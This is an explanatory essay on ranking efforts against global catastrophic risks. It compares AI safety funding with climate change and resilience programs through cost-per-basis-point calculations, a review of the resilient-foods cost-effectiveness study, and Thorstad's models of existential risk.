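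Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in total in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so about a third went to AI safety. Much of the rest goes to problems lower on the 80,000 Hours list. For instance, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving's pledge to support cost-effective programs that save and improve lives.

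Other AI safety funders are smaller. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give between $20 million and $40 million, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*.

These allocations only weakly support the 80,000 Hours ranking because the two groups' views are far from independent. Coefficient Giving created the method, is 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and supplies some of the research behind the list.

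Much more money may be coming. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organizations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links a possible $40 billion a year in funding to two listings. Nobody knows how much of this money will arrive or what share will go to AI safety.

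### What the spending figures count

Published figures for AI safety and climate change count very different things:

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $1.6 trillion a year | All climate finance, including private investment | 80,000 Hours |
| About $100 billion a year | Government and grant money for climate change, as an order of magnitude | 80,000 Hours |
| $6–10 billion in 2024 | Climate philanthropy | 80,000 Hours |
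| About $1 billion a year | Government and grant money for AI alignment and control, using a high estimate | 80,000 Hours |
| $351 million in 2025 | One funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field | Coefficient Giving |

The two figures for government and grant money give a climate-to-AI ratio of 100. This is a fairer comparison than dividing the largest climate figure by the $1 billion for AI, which gives a ratio of 1,600. That climate figure includes wind farms that investors expect to make a profit, while the AI figure leaves out what companies spend on making their own models safe. Philanthropy for climate change is at most about ten times what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. That comparison is also imperfect because some commitments cover several years, such as a recent three-year, $68 million grant to the research group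 Epoch AI.

AI safety spending has also grown too fast for old figures to be useful. Toby Ord put it at only $10 million to $50 million in 2020, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

An analyst who changes the spending figure must also change the tractability estimate. If R includes every wind farm, doubling R means building twice as many wind farms, which would solve much more of the problem than doubling government grants would. The value of the next dollar doesn't depend on which spending is counted, so if switching from $100 billion to $1.6 trillion makes climate change look 16 times worse as a target, the analyst has probably forgotten to adjust tractability.

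Institutions are another measure of neglect. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, points out that climate change has the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and mandatory company disclosures in Australia, while AI has underfunded safety institutes and voluntary commitments. Chatonsky wants an intergovernmental panel for AI rather than cuts to climate efforts. 80,000 Hours also thinks climate change should receive more money.

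### A worked comparison of AI and climate change

This example uses Ord's existential risk estimates, the matching figures for government and grant money, and invented values for tractability that favor climate change:

| Input | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: existential risk this century | 10% | 0.1% |
| Current spending per year | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Tractability: share solved by doubling the spending | 1% | 10% |

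Doubling AI safety spending would cost $1 billion and remove 10% × 1% = 0.1 percentage points of existential risk, or $100 million per basis point. Doubling climate spending would cost $100 billion and remove 0.1% × 10% = 0.01 percentage points, or $100 billion per basis point. A dollar spent on AI safety therefore removes 1,000 times as much existential risk as a dollar spent on climate.

The next table shows how this lead changes. The last column replaces existential risk with the chance that more than 10% of humanity dies by 2100, using the earlier illustrative figures of 6% for AI and 1% for climate change.

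| Change to the inputs | AI's lead: existential risk | AI's lead: mass death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times | 60 times |
| Climate risk is ten times higher | 100 times | 6 times |
| AI is ten times less tractable | 100 times | 6 times |
| Both | 10 times | 0.6 times |

The method multiplies the scale of a risk by the shortage of spending on it, so a tenfold error in either changes the result tenfold. One such error would not reverse the ranking, but both together would put climate change ahead of AI on mass death. The gap in spending favors AI by a factor of 100 for both existential risk and mass death. The gap in scale adds another factor of 100 for existential risk but only 6 for mass death.

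Tractability is probably the weakest input. The scale that 80,000 Hours uses runs from 0.01% to 100%, a factor of 10,000, and analysts have no record of prevented AI takeovers to help them choose a value. Ord's climate estimate is also uncertain, but replacing it with Halstead's much lower one would increase AI's lead.

The problem that should receive the next dollar may not be the one that should receive the most money overall. If returns are logarithmic, the ideal budget funds each problem in proportion to its scale times its tractability. For existential risk, that product is 0.1% for AI and 0.01% for climate change, so AI should receive ten times as much as climate change. For mass death, the product is 0.06% for AI and 0.1% for climate change, so climate change should receive about 1.7 times as much as AI. Climate change currently receives 100 times as much, so the next dollar should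 still go to AI. But neither calculation includes the ordinary floods, heat deaths and air pollution that climate spending also prevents.

### When neglectedness is a poor guide

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. Neglect is a good sign only if people have ignored the problem for bad reasons, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. They might instead have looked into it and found nothing useful to do, which many scientists believe is the case with ageing.

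Returns can also rise as more money is spent. Suppose a system for checking that countries comply with an AI treaty costs $500 million, and a partly built system is useless because countries can cheat wherever there are no inspectors. The last $10 million then achieves far more than the first, because it completes the system. A donor would do better to join a project that is nearly funded than to start one that nobody else supports. 80,000 Hours thinks rising returns are uncommon across whole problems, though more likely within a single organization.

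AI safety may now have a related problem, a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is staff time and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, another donor might achieve less than the formula suggests, while another capable grantmaker or researcher might achieve more. Money given today could still help organizations hire and train people before larger amounts of funding arrive.

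The results also depend on how broadly an analyst defines each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to rank above a broad one, so "malaria" looks more pressing than "global health". "AI alignment and control" is narrow, while "climate change" includes everything from wind farms to flood defenses. Kemp and colleagues consider research on how warming could cause societies to collapse neglected, and this research might compare much better with AI safety than climate change as a whole does.

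### The leverage argument for climate philanthropy

The large existing budget for climate work can be a reason to give to it. A donor cannot add much to $100 billion, but could pay for advocacy that changes how governments spend it, or for early work on a technology that later becomes cheap enough to spread without subsidies. The German government's solar subsidies in the 2000s, for example, created the world's largest solar market and helped cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020, according to 80,000 Hours. Countries that had no part in the policy can now buy the cheaper panels.

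Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 10% chance of persuading a government to move $10 billion into climate programs that are twice as effective. The expected gain equals $1 billion of new climate spending, or 100 times the cost of the campaign. In the worked comparison, this would cut AI's lead on existential risk from 1,000 times to 10 times and put climate change ahead on mass death.

Critics can reply that AI campaigns may have as much leverage as climate campaigns. Companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in more powerful AI, so a law that made them spend 1% of that on safety would direct more money to it than all current grants do. If campaigns multiply money by 100 in both fields, AI keeps its original lead over climate change. Climate donors already spend $6 billion to $10 billion a year, and may have funded many of the best advocacy opportunities.

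The German example is also weaker evidence for philanthropy than for public subsidies, because the government paid for the program and a donor would need to know how much any campaign contributed to the decision. Many campaigns change nothing, so looking only at successes can make a 10% chance seem more reasonable than it is.

Timing could make priorities different for donors and for people choosing a career. The climate grantmaker Johannes Ackva told 80,000 Hours that climate policy, technology and emissions could be largely "locked in" within 10 to 15 years. A student might therefore do their best work too late to make much difference, but a donor could fund experienced campaigners now. 80,000 Hours ranks climate change below AI but still recommends the Founders Pledge Climate Change Fund to people who want to give to climate work.

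## Ranking ways to reduce the risks

Donors and governments pay for projects, and a good project against a modest risk can achieve more than a poor one against a large risk. Ranking projects takes five steps:

1. List what people could do at each stage of a catastrophe, from preventing it to recovering from it.
2. Estimate how much risk each option would remove, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).
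3. Divide the option's cost by the basis points it removes.
4. Work out what the next dollar would achieve, as well as the average one.
5. Attach a range to every estimate and check whether the order changes.

### Options at each stage

Willis and colleagues, the RAND team that compared the risks mainly in words, also listed ways to reduce each one. Their options for AI and climate change include the following:

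| Stage | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Make the hazard less likely | Develop safe and trustworthy systems; pause development until safety protocols exist | Monitor and slow the build-up of greenhouse gases |
| Disrupt the mechanism that leads to harm | Keep people in charge of high-risk decisions; monitor systems after release; keep the ability to roll them back | Offset warming with geoengineering; remove carbon dioxide from the air |
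| Respond and recover | None | Scale up existing disaster response and recovery |

They leave out recovery from an AI catastrophe because of "the uncertainty about potential pathways and outcomes". RAND knows of no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, so money can go only to limiting the damage and helping the survivors.

The empty AI entry seems too pessimistic for some disasters. If an AI-driven cyberattack shut down a power grid, hospitals with generators and paper records would recover faster than those without. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) proposes a resilience agenda for this kind of dependence, because American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. For a permanent AI takeover, though, the measures that matter are still those in the first two rows.

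RAND's table gives no costs, and some of its options may be politically infeasible. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, experts rated 11 categories of measures over three rounds in early 2025. They were not optimistic that most were feasible or desirable, and they grew more skeptical over the rounds. An analyst should therefore multiply the benefit of a proposed law by the chance that it passes. Suppose a $20 million campaign supports a law that would remove 20 basis points of risk. With a 5% chance of success, the campaign costs $20 million per basis point of expected risk reduction. With a 1% chance, it costs $100 million per basis point.

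### Cost per basis point

The calculation for a single project is short:

K = C / (10,000 × R × f)

K is the cost per basis point, C is the cost of the project, R is the risk it addresses and f is the fraction of that risk it removes. The 10,000 converts a probability into basis points.

Three hypothetical programs show how the ranking works. One pays for AI safety research, one cuts emissions, and one prepares food supplies and emergency services for nuclear war, pandemics and volcanic eruptions. All the risks are existential and cover the same century.

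| Program | Cost | Risk | Fraction removed | Basis points removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $100 million | 5% | 1/100 | 5 | $20 million |
| Climate | $1 billion | 0.1% | 1/100 | 0.1 | $10 billion |
| General resilience | $100 million | 2% combined | 1/50 | 4 | $25 million |

AI safety ranks first, narrowly ahead of resilience. The climate program costs 500 times as much as the AI program per basis point of risk removed. Both programs remove the same fraction of the risk they address, but the climate risk is 50 times smaller and the climate program costs ten times as much.

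Changing the inputs one or two at a time shows how secure each place in the order is:

| Change | AI safety | Climate | Resilience | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $10 billion | $25 million | AI safety |
| AI program removes 1/200 of the risk | $40 million | $10 billion | $25 million | Resilience |
| AI risk is 2% | $50 million | $10 billion | $25 million | Resilience |
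| Climate risk is 1% | $20 million | $1 billion | $25 million | AI safety |
| Climate program has 100 times the effect through advocacy | $20 million | $100 million | $25 million | AI safety |
| Both climate changes | $20 million | $10 million | $25 million | Climate |

Resilience ranks above AI safety if the AI risk is below 4%, or if safety research removes less than 1/125 of that risk. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely, so an analyst should treat the two programs as tied. The climate program ranks first only with two large changes in the assumptions, although people who believe climate advocacy has high leverage already accept one of them.

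#### The next dollar

These figures are averages over each program's whole budget, so they can hide how quickly the returns fall. Suppose the first $50 million of AI safety money removes four basis points of risk and the next $50 million removes only one. The average cost is $20 million per basis point, but each basis point costs $12.5 million in the first half and $50 million in the second. If someone else has already funded the first half, the next donor should choose resilience.

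#### Ranges

Suppose instead that the AI program is equally likely to remove nine basis points or one. It still removes five on average, at $20 million per basis point. Averaging the two possible costs per basis point, about $11 million and $100 million, would give a misleading $56 million. The correct method is to divide the program's total cost by the average number of basis points removed.

If the resilience program always removed four basis points, it would now be the better purchase half of the time, even though it removes less on average. Asking which option is probably better is therefore different from asking which is better on average. The best-known comparison of AI safety with resilience includes answers to both questions.

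### Resilient foods against AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with research on foods that need little or no sunlight. Examples include mushrooms, sugar made from plant fiber, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and seaweed, which can grow in dim light. Such foods would matter most after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, when smoke could block the sun for five to ten years. The world stores about six months of food. By one estimate, which assumes no aid or migration, about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would starve if the sun were blocked for five years.

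Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive, and doing it quickly would raise prices and leave millions of people malnourished. Research and planning would be much cheaper, because most factories would survive the war and could switch to making food.

The comparison uses a Monte Carlo model. A computer picks a value for each uncertain input from a range, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times to produce a range of results. There are two versions. The survey version uses the answers of researchers who study global catastrophes for some of its inputs, while Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's four authors, supplied the inputs for the expert version. Their average inputs for food were:

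| Input | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Time for which the preparation stays useful | 20 years | 75 years |
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war, per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a sudden 10% fall in world food production, per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost after the war | 42% | 7% |
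| Share lost after the 10% fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the war's long-term harm that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the 10% fall's long-term harm that preparation prevents | 30% | 30% |

Both versions use the same model of AI safety, which puts the existential risk from AI at about 5% and assumes that 500 researchers will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive. Doubling their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes, or 0.006% per researcher. The model multiplies this figure by 1.4 because diminishing returns make an extra researcher more effective than the average one in a doubled workforce, and then by 2.3 because each recruit attracts others. One new researcher therefore removes about 0.02% of the AI risk, which lowers existential risk by a tenth of a basis point, over a career that costs $6 million. These average inputs imply a cost of roughly $60 million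 per basis point.

Resilient foods came out ahead in every comparison:

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey: ratio to AI safety | Survey: chance that foods are better | Expert: ratio to AI safety | Expert: chance that foods are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over the whole program | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 3–4 | 93% |

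The ratio is the average cost-effectiveness of resilient foods divided by that of AI safety. It falls steeply down the table because Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns, and people had spent less than $1 million on preparing these foods for a catastrophe. They compare resilient foods at that low level of spending with AI safety after $3 billion, so much of the 400-fold advantage comes from how little had been spent on the foods.

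The percentages describe only the uncertainty inside the model. A 98% figure is not a past success rate, since there are no similar projects to count. Denkenberger and colleagues say uncertainty about the model's structure and the distant future substantially lowers their confidence.

#### How much depends on the harm from nuclear war

The survey version assumes far more danger than most of the field does. Multiplying its average inputs gives an expected loss of 0.25% of humanity's potential per year from nuclear war (0.6% × 42%) and 0.39% from 10% food shortfalls (3% × 13%). At those rates, humanity would lose nearly half of its potential over a century. But the AI part of the same model puts the total existential risk over a century at 16%, which is hard to reconcile with that loss.

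The expert version is more moderate, but its loss of about 3.5% over a century is still 35 times Toby Ord's estimate of 0.1% for nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5% per century, or 0.05% per year, so his two figures imply that about one such war in 50 would be existential. With his numbers, the next dollar spent on resilient foods in the expert version is about three times as cost-effective as one spent on AI safety, down from 100 times. Averaged over the whole program, AI safety becomes about three times as cost-effective as foods. The first few million dollars for resilient foods therefore look good even on Ord's view of nuclear war, but the full program does not clearly beat AI safety.

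Denkenberger and colleagues tested the result by moving inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. They had to change three inputs in the survey version and five in the expert version before AI safety became the better use of the next dollar. The result is therefore stable within the chosen ranges, but the ranges could be wrong.

#### The reviews and the reply

Three reviewers assessed *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal, an organization that publishes evaluations of research, and their comments are online. Their overall scores were 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. The lowest came from Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, who still gave the paper 90 for its relevance to global priorities.

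Bates argued that the model should have compared both resilient foods and AI safety with doing nothing, because a mediocre case for resilient foods could look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety. Doing nothing might also turn out better than it sounds, because if these foods were cheap enough for poor people to buy in a shortage, companies could expect large profits and might develop them without donations.

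The cost estimate worried Bates even more. It seemed "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million of research could prevent roughly 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The estimate appeared to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and supplying the raw materials, and to depend on distribution networks surviving the war. Bates also questioned the value of the first dollar. If the money pays for an invention that works only when finished, everything spent before the last dollar achieves nothing, and the 400-fold ratio has no basis.

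The expert evidence was also limited. Eight of the 32 researchers who received the survey replied, and two of those eight were authors of the paper. Bates described the expert version as another survey with one respondent, who was also an author. Agreement between the two versions is therefore weak confirmation.

In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023), published alongside the reviews, Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They defended early spending, arguing that cheap research can identify the most promising foods before anyone pays for a pilot plant. They said Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs before choosing his own. They also said they wanted more money for resilient foods and had not meant to take any from AI safety.

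The reply also gives a direct estimate of 500 basis points per billion dollars, or $2 million per basis point. Readers can compare this figure with any other project's, which answers part of Bates's complaint. If the true cost of the program were ten times higher, the figure would be $20 million, the same as for the invented AI program. The reply compares its estimate with a benchmark for the last dollar of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, of $200 trillion to save the world, or $20 billion per basis point. Even the invented climate program costs less than that per basis point.

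Another reviewer, the political scientist Scott Janzwood, raised a possible conflict of interest. Three of the four authors have ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which could gain funding if donors accepted the paper's conclusion. Janzwood, who disclosed a friendship with Sandberg, thought the paper's disclosure was sufficient. He considered such self-advocacy common and hard to avoid, since the people who know a subject best usually work on it. That is fair, but the conflict matters more here than it would in a laboratory study, because the authors and other people linked to ALLFED supplied many of the numbers. Bates suggested running the model without those numbers, which would be a simple way to test their effect.

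In 2021, Denkenberger and colleagues used a similar model to compare AI safety with preparing for a worldwide loss of electricity, for example after a solar storm. They also found that the next dollar would be better spent on preparation. The two studies share too many methods and authors to count as independent evidence that resilience beats AI safety.

### What better information is worth

When two options are this close, it may be better to pay for research before choosing. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, offers a way to calculate how much that research is worth ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk). In a simplified form:

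W = C₁ × (B₂ / B₁) − C₂

W is the most anyone should pay for the research. C₁ is the cost of the best option without the research, and B₁ is the number of basis points it removes. C₂ and B₂ are the expected values of the same two quantities for whatever option looks best after the research.

The AI safety program removes either nine basis points or one, with equal probability, and the resilience program always removes four. Each costs $100 million. Without research, a donor would pick AI safety and remove five basis points on average. With perfect research, the donor would fund AI safety if it removes nine and resilience if it doesn't, removing (9 + 4) / 2 = 6.5 basis points on average. W is therefore 100 × (6.5 / 5) − 100 = $30 million. Real research would be worth less because it leaves some uncertainty.

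Barrett's example compares two ways of protecting against asteroids, comets and nuclear war. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years. Storing a year of cheap food for seven billion people would cost $1.8 trillion. If the analysis covers only asteroids and comets, tracking is about 20 times as cost-effective as storing food. If it also covers nuclear war, storing food is about 2.5 times as cost-effective as tracking, because the stockpile also protects against nuclear war, which is much more likely.

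The inputs are deliberately rough, but the example shows a serious weakness in studying one hazard at a time. When the model leaves out nuclear war, it gives a 99.9% chance that tracking is better than food, so an asteroid specialist would be almost certain that tracking was the better choice. When the model includes nuclear war, it gives an 80% chance that food is better. Research to find out which is better would be worth up to $400 million if nuclear war is left out and up to $2 billion if it is included.

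Barrett's method also offers a practical way to build a list. An analyst can fund the most cost-effective project, then the next, and stop when the money runs out or the risk is low enough, without having to find the perfect combination. In practice, no single body controls the whole budget, and a space agency can't easily spend its asteroid money on grain. The list is therefore more useful for helping each funder improve its own choices than for directing all funders at once.

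### What governments should pay for people now alive

A ranking shows which project to fund first, but not whether the last one is worth its cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley answer this question for the United States using the cost-benefit analysis its agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They count only the benefits to Americans, so their argument does not require concern for distant generations.

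Agencies work out what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $70 to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the amount per life saved is $11.8 million, and its low estimate is about $7 million.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the chance that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will cause one at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

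They then propose a set of measures that includes better laboratory safety, vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

- At least five in nine people die in the catastrophe, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
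- Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.
- About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The measures pass the test even if only the last figure counts. If removing ten basis points is worth $517 billion, the government should pay up to about $52 billion to remove each basis point. That limit is 2,600 times what the invented AI program costs per basis point, which suggests that governments should fund many projects well below the top of the list. The climate program, at $10 billion, would also pass if it prevented equally deadly catastrophes, but most of its benefits would come more than ten years from now, and discounting would shrink them.

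The weakest part of the case is the assumed 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of the world, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim clearer but adds no evidence for it. A 0.1-point reduction would remove about a twentieth of the total risk, which seems plausible. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is much more ambitious. They also assume that every AI catastrophe in Ord's estimate would kill five billion people, although some could involve a permanent loss of control with few deaths.

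Adding the measures together hides large differences between them. Biological defenses account for nearly all of the cost, while AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion. At $52 billion per basis point of risk, the AI safety spending would pay for itself by removing a fifth of a basis point. An analyst should therefore test each measure separately, since a very good measure could make the whole package pass even if another measure in it is poor.

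Shulman and Thornley use the same distinction to criticize an influential early paper, Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). They object that it counts the lives of future generations when calculating cost-effectiveness, then compares the result with a limit that governments set for saving people today. A government that approved every project that passed this test would spend more than most voters would accept.

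### Prevention or resilience

The two leading invented programs represent different strategies: preventing one particular catastrophe, and building general resilience to many.

The estimate for the hypothetical resilience program includes only known hazards, but some preparation would also help against unknown ones. Ord estimates a 3.3% chance that unforeseen human-made risks will cause an existential catastrophe. If the program also removed 1/250 of that risk, it would remove 1.3 more basis points, and its cost would fall from $25 million to about $19 million per basis point, slightly less than the AI program's.

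Resilience also helps in smaller disasters, which happen more often. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that preparing for a 10% fall in food production would save lives for $0.20 to $400 each, though the reviewers' doubts about costs also apply to this estimate. Aid agencies could fund this preparation from their ordinary budgets without accepting any argument about human extinction.

However, some kinds of resilience do little for people today. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. A refuge for 1,000 people would save almost nobody in a disaster that killed billions, so it would fail a normal cost-benefit test. But it could matter enormously for the long term. They think governments should fund refuges only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for that long-term benefit.

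Preparing for a disaster might also make leaders less careful to avoid it. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate this effect from the Cold War. The discovery of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war about tenfold, and nuclear arsenals then shrank by around 20%, reducing the damage they could do by perhaps 10%. If the discovery caused all of that reduction, a 1,000% rise in expected deaths cut the potential damage by 10%. This suggests that a food plan that lowered expected deaths would lose only about 1% of its benefit to reduced caution. The estimate relies on a single historical case, but the effect would have to be many times larger to change the ranking.

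#### Resilience to AI

The disagreement is sharpest over AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want a broad set of defenses, with making AI systems pursue the right goals as only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central. They expect highly capable AI models to be widely available, so society needs protection even if most developers are careful, because one company's safety research does not stop a criminal from using another company's model.

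Their position also depends on how quickly AI can change the world. They expect people and organizations to adapt slowly, which would limit the pace of change and leave time to strengthen defenses. Two of them argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is a transformative technology like electricity rather than something like a separate species. If they are right, most AI disasters would be accumulative, and resilience helps far more against those than against a rapid takeover.

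Like the advocates of resilient foods, Kapoor and colleagues have a stake in the answer, since their essay announces a new nonprofit that will study societal resilience. Their claim that resilience is neglected is still plausible. The largest AI safety funder describes its grants as supporting technical safety, security and field building, and RAND's table lists nothing under recovery.

An analyst could settle part of this dispute by splitting the AI risk by type. Suppose 4 percentage points of the 5% come from a rapid takeover and 1 point comes from gradual damage or misuse. A $100 million resilience program that removed a fiftieth of the second part would reduce the total risk by two basis points, at a cost of $50 million per basis point. If the split were reversed, the same program would remove eight basis points at $12.5 million each, which is less than the safety research costs per basis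 point. People who disagree about resilience to AI may therefore agree about the total risk and disagree only about how it divides between the two types.

### Why fund more than one option

Denkenberger and colleagues use the three-layer model of defense (prevention, response and resilience) to argue that funding all the layers equally is usually best, because each can be improved cheaply in some ways. This makes sense if money improves each layer about equally, which is unlikely for a rapid AI takeover.

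Falling returns give a more general reason to spread the money. Suppose each $100 million program consists of two halves:

| Purchase | Cost | Basis points removed |
|---|---|---|
| First half of AI safety | $50 million | 4 |
| Second half of AI safety | $50 million | 1 |
| First half of resilience | $50 million | 3 |
| Second half of resilience | $50 million | 1 |

A donor with $100 million could reduce existential risk by five basis points by funding only AI safety, or by four by funding only resilience. Spending $50 million on the first half of each program would reduce it by seven, so splitting the money is better even though AI safety is the better program overall.

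Projects can also change each other's value. If an arms control treaty halved the 2% combined risk in the earlier example, the resilience program would remove two basis points instead of four, and its cost would rise to $50 million per basis point. An analyst should therefore recalculate the list after every large purchase.

Governments also can't simply evaluate very expensive projects one at a time. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that decisions about different catastrophes depend on each other, and the American Economic Association summarizes their advice as considering all the sources of risk at once. A society might face five catastrophes, find that preventing each one would be worth the cost, and still do best to prevent only three. Each project reduces people's income, and the poorer they become, the more it hurts to pay for the next one. This problem hardly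 arises for a $100 million grant, but it would for a program that cost several percent of the world's income. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, a later draft by Pindyck and Martin (2017), extends the model to catastrophes that cause deaths as well as economic losses.

Uncertainty is a weaker reason to diversify than it appears. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but a donor who wants to reduce risk as much as possible on average has no reason to accept a lower average in exchange for a more certain result. Janzwood suggests that most risk analysts would want research funding spread across different kinds of risk. This is sensible for a government, whose budget is large enough to exhaust the best opportunities in any one field. A $10,000 donation is too small to noticeably reduce the returns on any option, so it usually makes sense to give it all to the one where an extra dollar reduces risk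 most, and let other donors' choices provide the variety.

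## Testing a ranking against its assumptions

The ranking of AI safety, resilience and climate programs was based on how many basis points of existential risk each one removes. The value of a basis point depends on how long civilization would otherwise last, how many people would live in it, and whether it could recover from lesser disasters. An analyst can test assumptions about these factors by putting them into a small model and changing one at a time.

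### When risk stays high

Most people would take a high level of existential risk as a reason to work on reducing it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that it can weaken the case instead. He starts with a model from Toby Ord in which each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century brings the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

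V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v / r, which is this century's v plus the v(1 − r) / r that follows. The gain is therefore:

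f × r × (v / r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and these two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century, which is a great deal but not the astronomical amount that some longtermists expect.

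Pessimism about risk lowers the value of a risk reduction more when the reduction is a fixed number of basis points. A reduction of one basis point is worth 0.0001 × v / r, which is 10% of a century's value if r is 0.1% but only 0.05% if r is 20%.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, for example because more people live in them. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% if value stays constant, grows in proportion to the number of centuries, or grows with its square:

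| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |

Growth can make the gain enormous, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. Longer-lasting protection also helps less than one might expect. If r is 20%, cutting it to 18% in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to risks that change over time and protection that lasts for different periods, so analysts can test these assumptions too.

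### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high also think it will fall. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. If the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, q, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

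f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q) / q

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is never more than v. The second covers the safe future. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones and by the value of the safe period. The table gives the value of a 10% cut when r is 20%:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
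|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The long-term case for reducing risk is strong again if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. High risk can then be a reason to act. The second term is largest when r = 1/N, where r is the risk per century and N is the number of dangerous centuries. With two dangerous centuries, the gain keeps growing until the risk reaches 50% per century. With fifty, the term peaks at 2%, and at higher risks humanity will probably die out whatever people do this century.

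Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people. A united humanity would have at most 20 times as many citizens to protect as one of these countries, and so at most 20 times the reason to reduce the risk. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies should spend more on safety because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. *High risk, low reward* objects that his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also aim one at Earth.

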